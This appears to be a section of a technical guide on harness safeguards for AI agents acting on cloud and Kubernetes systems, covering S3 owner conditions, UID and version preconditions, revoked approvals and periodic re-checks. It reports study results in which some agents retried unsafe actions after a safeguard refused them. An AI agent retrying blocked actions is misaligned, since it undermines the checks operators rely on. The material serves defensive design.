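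#### The expected owner of an S3 bucket

Amazon's storage service, S3, finds a bucket (a container for files) by its name. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* describes a developer who forgets to change a bucket name at release, so the live application writes production data into a test account. Adding `--expected-bucket-owner 111122223333` to the command prevents this. S3 compares the bucket owner's account ID with that number before it processes the request, and returns "Access Denied" if they differ. A copy needs a second parameter to check the owner of the source bucket.

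Some operations, including creating a bucket and listing all buckets, don't support the condition. S3 silently ignores the parameter on those requests, so a developer whose harness adds it everywhere could overestimate the protection. The condition also doesn't check the bucket's configuration.

The caller can leave the parameter out, but the bucket's owner can make a related condition compulsory. According to AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets*, a bucket policy can require uploads to include a condition on the existing object, such as that it still matches the version the caller read. Such a policy works even if the agent bypasses the harness's wrapper.

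#### Kubernetes UIDs and versions

A request to restart `checkout` can include the UID from the record:

```
kubectl --kubeconfig /run/agent/staging.yaml -n shop \
  patch deployment checkout -p '{
    "metadata": {"uid": "b2066f18"},
    "spec": {"template": {"metadata": {"annotations": {
      "kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt": "2026-12-04T13:42:00Z"}}}}}'
```

A request can't change an object's UID in Kubernetes, so the server rejects this patch if the UID in it differs from that of the server's `checkout`. For a deletion, the UID goes in the `preconditions` field.

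Both kinds of request can also include the object's `resourceVersion`, which changes whenever the object changes. The server then refuses the request if the object has changed since the harness read it. This is useful before an action that depends on the object's contents, but it causes many unnecessary refusals, because a deployment's version changes even when one of its containers restarts. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a version check blocked 80% of actions where the intervening change was harmless.

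A condition that covered only the relevant facts, such as "this snapshot has passed validation", blocked none of those actions, but it let through all five types of hazard it had not been written to cover. Checking the UID is usually enough for a restart. Before a deletion, the extra refusals from a broader condition are worth accepting.

What the agent learns from a refusal affects what it does next. In the same study, agents that learned only that the version had changed, and could reread the target only from an outdated copy, retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals. Agents that learned which condition had failed and its current value retried after 1.6%. A wrong UID should end the run anyway, but after a version conflict the harness should return the specific reason.

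### When the approval changes

None of these methods detects a withdrawn approval, because the target stays the same. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with agents that fixed a bug and then published the result. In twelve runs, the owner revoked the approval for production without telling the agent. A publishing service that checked only the resource accepted all twelve releases, while one that also checked the current approval, in the same step as the write, accepted none. After eleven of the twelve refusals, the agent published instead to staging, which had its own approval and was listed as a fallback in the agent's instructions.

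Few services can check an outside approval as part of a write. The harness can approximate this check by withdrawing each credential when the agent no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that does this at the end of each subtask. It rejected all ten later attempts to use the old permission, while an otherwise identical system that didn't withdraw permissions allowed all ten. The design nearly guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the system works. The shop could withdraw push access once the agent has finished its configuration changes.

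An approval can also be out of date by the time the agent receives it. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a purchase waits for human review while another agent spends most of the team's remaining budget. A purchase approved on the old balance would exceed the limit, so the system has to check the budget again when the review ends.

Both *Matoi* (2026) and *AID-Guard* (2026) point out that withdrawing approval can't stop a request that has already been sent. If the harness stops a run just after the agent sends a command, someone has to check the target to see whether the command took effect. Repeating the command without checking could restart or delete something twice.

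### When to repeat the checks

Some actions can't carry an identity, and some facts, such as outbound access, don't belong to any one action. So the harness also has to repeat checks during the run, on three kinds of occasion.

**Checks can be repeated on a timer.** If the environment changes at the invented rate of 1% per hour and is checked only at the start, an action at a random point in a 34-hour run has about a 15% chance of happening in a changed environment. Hourly checks reduce this to about 0.5%, and checks every ten minutes to about 0.08%. These figures assume that a change lasts until the next check, which finds it and stops the run. Identity queries are quick enough to repeat every few minutes. The shop's network controls take a minute, so repeating them hourly is more practical.

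**After named events.** The harness should repeat the affected checks when:

- a tool obtains new credentials
- a kubeconfig, Git or cloud configuration file changes
- a tool appears or its description changes
- the runtime restarts or resumes after a pause
- a person finishes reviewing a request
- the approver changes the record, or it expires
- a target disappears or presents a different certificate

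Just before an irreversible action such as a deletion, a push or a restart, the harness should confirm the principal, the target and the approval again, even if the last timed check was a minute ago. It should do this in addition to attaching the target's UID, because the UID doesn't show which principal is making the request.

A mismatch should stop the run, as it does at the start. After an unknown result, the harness can hold the agent's next tool call while it retries the probe, and end the run if the retries fail. The stop report should list the actions the agent completed after the last passed check, because some of them may have reached the wrong system.

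### A context that changes midway

Suppose the shop's agent spends a day trying settings for `checkout` and restarts it after each change. As in the earlier example, the runtime can reach production, which uses the same names and permissions as staging. The preflight check passes at 09:14, and the first restarts go to staging. At 13:20, a release job that shares the runtime's home directory changes the kubeconfig there. At 13:42, the agent requests another restart.

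The release job might switch the current context to production, or it might overwrite the `staging` entry with production's address and credential. The table shows what each safeguard would do by itself.

| Safeguard | Job switches the current context | Job overwrites the `staging` entry |
|---|---|---|
| Preflight check only | Production restarts | Production restarts |
| Checks every hour, at 13:14 and 14:14 | Production restarts, and the harness finds out 32 minutes later | The same |
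| `--context staging` in the command | Staging restarts | Production restarts |
| Cluster check just before the command | The harness stops the run | The harness stops the run |
| UID of `checkout` in the request | Production refuses | Production refuses |
| Separate kubeconfig that no job can change | Staging restarts | Staging restarts |

With only the preflight check, the agent would probably go on restarting production all afternoon, since every command would succeed.

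The separate kubeconfig is the only safeguard that both protects production and lets the work continue in either case. The team should still include the UID, because the file doesn't help if someone deletes and recreates `checkout`, or if the address in the file later leads to another cluster. The harness can add the file and the UID to every restart without extra work by the agent.
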